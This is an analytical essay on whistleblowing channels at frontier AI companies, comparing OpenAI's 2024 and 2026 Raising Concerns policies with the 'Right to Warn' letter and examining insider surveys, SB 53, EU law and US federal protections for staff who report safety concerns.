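On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of frontier AI developers published the "Right to Warn" letter. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. Confidentiality agreements let them raise these risks only with the companies that might be failing to deal with them. They made four demands, but accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process for reporting concerns to its board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it before going public.

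OpenAI published a three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares both versions with the letter.

| What the letter asked for | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism about risk, and no loss of vested benefits for it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, for current and former staff | Anonymous company line; some misconduct reports go to a board committee | Anonymous company line; safety concerns may also reach a board committee |
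| Freedom to raise concerns in public if trade secrets stay safe | Covers reports to government agencies only | Covers reports to public authorities, including Congress |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other routes fail | No such promise | Only in the EU, in limited circumstances |

Outside Europe, the policies partly met the second demand and did little about the other three. OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, before the letter was published, so the letter can't have prompted it. The company says it has no access to data that would identify an anonymous reporter, but the letter asked for anonymity that staff could verify.

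### What happens to a report at OpenAI

Under the 2024 policy, OpenAI investigated reports that someone had broken the law or a company policy. It sent concerns about business decisions, including launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. So if an engineer thought a launch was reckless but couldn't name a rule it broke, her concern would have gone to the people planning it.

OpenAI's 2026 policy sets out a separate process for "AI Safety Concerns". The Compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. They can then take the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

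OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation, it may contact the person who made the report again 30 to 45 days later to ask about retaliation.

It isn't obvious which process would handle a report about a skipped test. The policy lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as a safety concern, but intentional violations of AI safety policies as misconduct. If the engineer's manager skipped the test on purpose, her report should lead to an investigation. If he misread the framework, it might lead only to a review. She may not know whether he did it on purpose, and an investigation would be the best way to find out.

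The lighter process is reasonable in one respect: safety decisions involve judgement, and if OpenAI treated every disputed launch as possible misconduct, staff might become more guarded in the ordinary discussions where most problems come up. According to the policy, those discussions are often the best place to raise safety concerns. But an engineer goes to Compliance because discussion has failed, and a deadline would then help her.

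The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the first policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version at least partly addresses 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It praises the new timelines, although OpenAI sets them out only for misconduct. It also notes that the policy offers no appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome.

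AIWI's most serious criticism is that staff may not be able to enforce the promise of no retaliation. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", so the company can dismiss them for almost any reason, and an internal policy doesn't usually change that. If staff can't enforce the promise, they have to decide whether to believe it, as with any other public commitment.

### What other developers have published

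In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what seven companies had disclosed about their whistleblowing policies.

| Company | What it had disclosed by July 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its full policy |
| Anthropic | A commitment in its safety framework and a comment on progress |
| Google DeepMind | The code of conduct of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | A mention in its code of conduct, a reporting line and its harassment policy |
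| xAI | No policy, but answers to all 16 relevant survey questions |
| DeepSeek and Zhipu AI | Nothing |

OpenAI's lead here is surprising because its safety framework scored only 25% for a speak-up culture in the evaluation described earlier, while Anthropic's scored 90%. Anthropic's framework contained the better commitment, but OpenAI had explained to its staff and the public how its reporting system was meant to work.

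xAI said that it had a policy but kept it private. The reason it gave, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". People deciding whether to become xAI employees might still want to read it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that by November 2025 Anthropic had named the three main channels through which its staff can report safety concerns. By January 2026 Anthropic had also released a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI still considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive, and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs. In June 2026 AIWI's campaign page still listed OpenAI as the exception.

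A published policy lets outsiders find gaps, as AIWI did with OpenAI's. But publication doesn't show that the system works, and a company with a private policy might treat its staff better. OpenAI published its policy only after the row over its exit agreements, so publication may reflect public pressure more than how safe its staff feel.

### What insiders say about using the channels

*AI Companies*, AIWI's page campaigning for these policies to be published, reports interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers. Many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the system was a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took the training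 on internal whistleblowing. If that is true, a company could solve the problem by requiring everyone to take the training.

Another respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A written policy offers limited help with this. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An engineer who gets a poor performance review two months after reporting her manager would find it hard to prove that the review was retaliation.

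AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. People who distrust their employer are probably more likely to talk to an organisation that helps whistleblowers, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are. But the interviews do suggest that some staff don't know where to take a report, which is a more basic problem than doubting the chief executive's sincerity.

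Leaders could easily fix that part. If a chief executive tells an all-staff meeting which number to call to report a concern and who answers it, staff can check this immediately, so they learn something even if they don't trust the chief executive.

AIWI also gives insiders a list of things to find out before they report. The list includes how the company treated people who reported concerns earlier, whether those who handle reports are independent of management, and whether the report would suit the leaders' commercial aims, but it doesn't include leaders' speeches about safety.

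It warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research by Kohn and colleagues that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally. Suppose that 950 people report inside their companies and 50 go to a regulator, and that 90 of the internal reporters and 10 of those who go to the regulator suffer retaliation. Internal reporters would make up 90% of the cases, but their risk would be about 9%, compared with 20% for those who went to the regulator.

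### How many reports are there?

None of the six AI companies that AIWI rated in August 2025 published figures on how many whistleblowing reports they received, what came of them or how many whistleblowers complained of retaliation. By comparison, a 2024 study cited by AIWI found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

A large number of internal reports does not necessarily reflect badly on a company. AIWI also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Staff at those companies may have caught problems early, or well-run companies may have had staff who were more willing to report. Either way, a lack of hotline reports is a poor reason for investors to have confidence in a company.

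Hotline figures would also miss much of what staff say to each other and to their managers. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, many researchers talked in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners. These conversations might not appear in a compliance team's records. Some would count as internal reporting if a manager took part, but complaining to a colleague over dinner would not.

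### The survey that found 82% had stayed silent

In an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

Although the headline was about safety, the question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. Someone would count whether they kept quiet about an inflated accuracy figure in a sales presentation or about a model that could help build a weapon.

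The survey does not measure how often AI workers report concerns, so it would also be wrong to conclude that only 18% of them do. The 82% would include a researcher who had raised ten problems but kept quiet about an eleventh, and an engineer who said nothing in the meeting but told her manager afterwards, which is internal reporting.

The result also depends on who answered. "AI workers" could include people at any company that builds software with AI, and most of those companies are not frontier developers. If participation was voluntary, people with a complaint had more reason to take part. A marketing agency also benefits from a striking number because it gets the agency's name into the news. Some of the other findings were about whether companies are honest in public, and such an agency might hope to sell advice on that subject.

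The reasons people gave for staying silent are more useful than the 82% figure, though both come from the same respondents. They cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry (42%) and fear of losing equity or vesting (40%). A company can ease the fear of losing equity by changing its share agreements, as the "Right to Warn" signatories had asked. It can do much less about the fear of blacklisting, because its promise not to retaliate doesn't bind other companies.

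### How a promise turns a disagreement into a breach

If an engineer tells Compliance that a launch is too risky, her manager can honestly reply that other experts disagree. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff in this position to consider whether the decision was made "with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate", and says that if it was, disagreement alone doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. So the engineer has to show that her judgement is better than her manager's.

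Suppose a company commits in its safety framework to running a particular test before every launch, and an employee reports that the test is missing from the launch record. A compliance officer who knows little about AI can check this in an afternoon. The employee doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or accuse anyone of bad judgement. She can also describe her report as helping the company keep its word, which is easier to say to a manager than "I think you are wrong".

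This may be the most direct way a public commitment helps someone who reports a concern. It works even if the chief executive never meant the promise, as long as it stays in the document.

For *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether their policies explicitly cover violations of the public safety framework, and separately whether they cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. A company that covered only the first would protect an engineer who reported that a required test was missing, but might not protect a colleague who reported only that she thought the launch was reckless.

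A public commitment stops helping staff report concerns once the company withdraws it. Since Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally, an employee who thinks it should pause can still say so, but she can presumably no longer report a failure to pause as a breach of that pledge. Vague wording has a similar effect. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous, so an employee who had reported a breach would have had to argue about judgement, as she would without a commitment.

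Specific promises could also draw attention away from dangers that nobody foresaw. A framework lists the risks its writers thought of. If staff come to think only breaches of the framework are worth reporting, they may say less about problems it leaves out, which may be the ones the company most needs to hear about.

### What California's law adds

Under SB 53, a large developer can break the law, as well as company policy, by skipping a test that its own framework requires. OpenAI's policy treats violations of AI safety law as misconduct even when they are unintentional, so the engineer could argue that the company should investigate her report even if her manager made an honest mistake.

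Staff can also take a concern to California's attorney general. According to OpenAI's policy, they can use the attorney general's hotline to report either a failure to comply with the law or a potentially catastrophic safety issue. A failure to comply is much easier to report, because an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company didn't do what it said it would. To report a catastrophic danger with the law's protection, she would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the law's high threshold.

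The law also forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Suppose the chief executive tells an interviewer that the company ran every test its framework requires, and the engineer knows it didn't. His statement may itself be a violation that she can report. The public commitment gives her a second piece of evidence, and he has a reason to check with her team before he speaks.

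SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel too. AIWI says the accompanying duties include monthly updates to the person who reported, a yearly notice to employees about their rights, and a separate process when senior leaders are the subject of the report. The company must also report to its officers and directors every quarter on how staff use the channel. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy met the core requirements but did not explicitly promise these things, though OpenAI may do them anyway. The omission of the separate process matters most for an engineer who thinks a senior leader gave the order to skip the test.

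OpenAI's policy doesn't restrict who can use the anonymous line, and AIWI takes this as a sign that the company regards all its employees as covered by SB 53. But a court could read the law more narrowly and exclude, for example, an engineer on a product team. SB 53 would then not protect her for making a report that OpenAI's policy allowed.

The attorney general must publish yearly figures, but these will cover only reports that reach his office. A company where staff solved every problem through the internal channel would not appear in them.

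### Europe and Washington

EU law comes closer to meeting the letter's fourth demand. According to OpenAI's policy, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive may protect someone who goes public after reporting internally or to an authority and getting no appropriate action in time. It may also protect someone who reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation. Former employees, job applicants and shareholders can qualify.

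These rules cover breaches of EU law, but not every danger. AIWI says they apply to violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. An engineer in Dublin who goes to a newspaper might therefore have legal protection that a colleague in San Francisco would not. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including media leaks, as misconduct. It protects staff who report to public authorities, but does not extend that protection to reports to journalists.

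American federal law can even favour people who bypass the company. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the strong protections against retaliation in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, cover only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. A chief executive who urges staff to bring problems to him first may be asking them to give up that protection. The ruling matters only for reports about securities violations, but an AI company that misleads investors about its safety tests could commit one.

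The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to protect staff who report safety concerns that current laws don't cover. It has supporters in both parties, but Congress had not passed it when AIWI reviewed the law in January 2026. Until it passes, staff outside California have more reason to depend on their company's promises.

### Separating the law from the leader

OpenAI changed its reporting policies after outside pressure. It published the first version after its exit agreements were exposed, and the second on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect. The second version includes a link to the law. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already working on the revision when AIWI's criticisms arrived, so the law is a more likely cause than AIWI's campaign, though the company may also have wanted a better policy for its own reasons. Nothing in this sequence suggests that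 a speech by OpenAI's chief executive prompted either version.

Law and leaders' words probably help with different problems. SB 53 can give the engineer a claim if her company dismisses her for reporting a breach. It can't easily stop her manager from leaving her out of meetings, and it can't help her if she doesn't know about it. A chief executive could tell staff about the law, publicly thank someone for a report that delayed a launch (with that person's permission), and discipline a manager who punished someone for reporting. Telling staff about the law works because they can check it, and the other two steps involve more than words.

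Researchers could separate the effect of leaders' commitments from that of the law by comparing offices of the same company. Staff in California, Texas and Ireland hear the same chief executive but have different legal protection, so a difference in their reporting rates would suggest that the law matters. Researchers could also compare companies within California, which have different leaders but are under the same law. Because offices may do different work, and Irish staff may be more or less willing to complain for reasons unrelated to law, changes in reporting rates after a new law or promise would be better evidence than the rates themselves.

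The companies have most of the data they would need to answer this question. They know which office each named report came from, and they could use an anonymous survey to estimate how many staff had seen something reportable. Under SB 53, the directors of a large frontier developer should already receive an account of these reports every quarter, and they could ask how the number of reports compares with the survey estimate.
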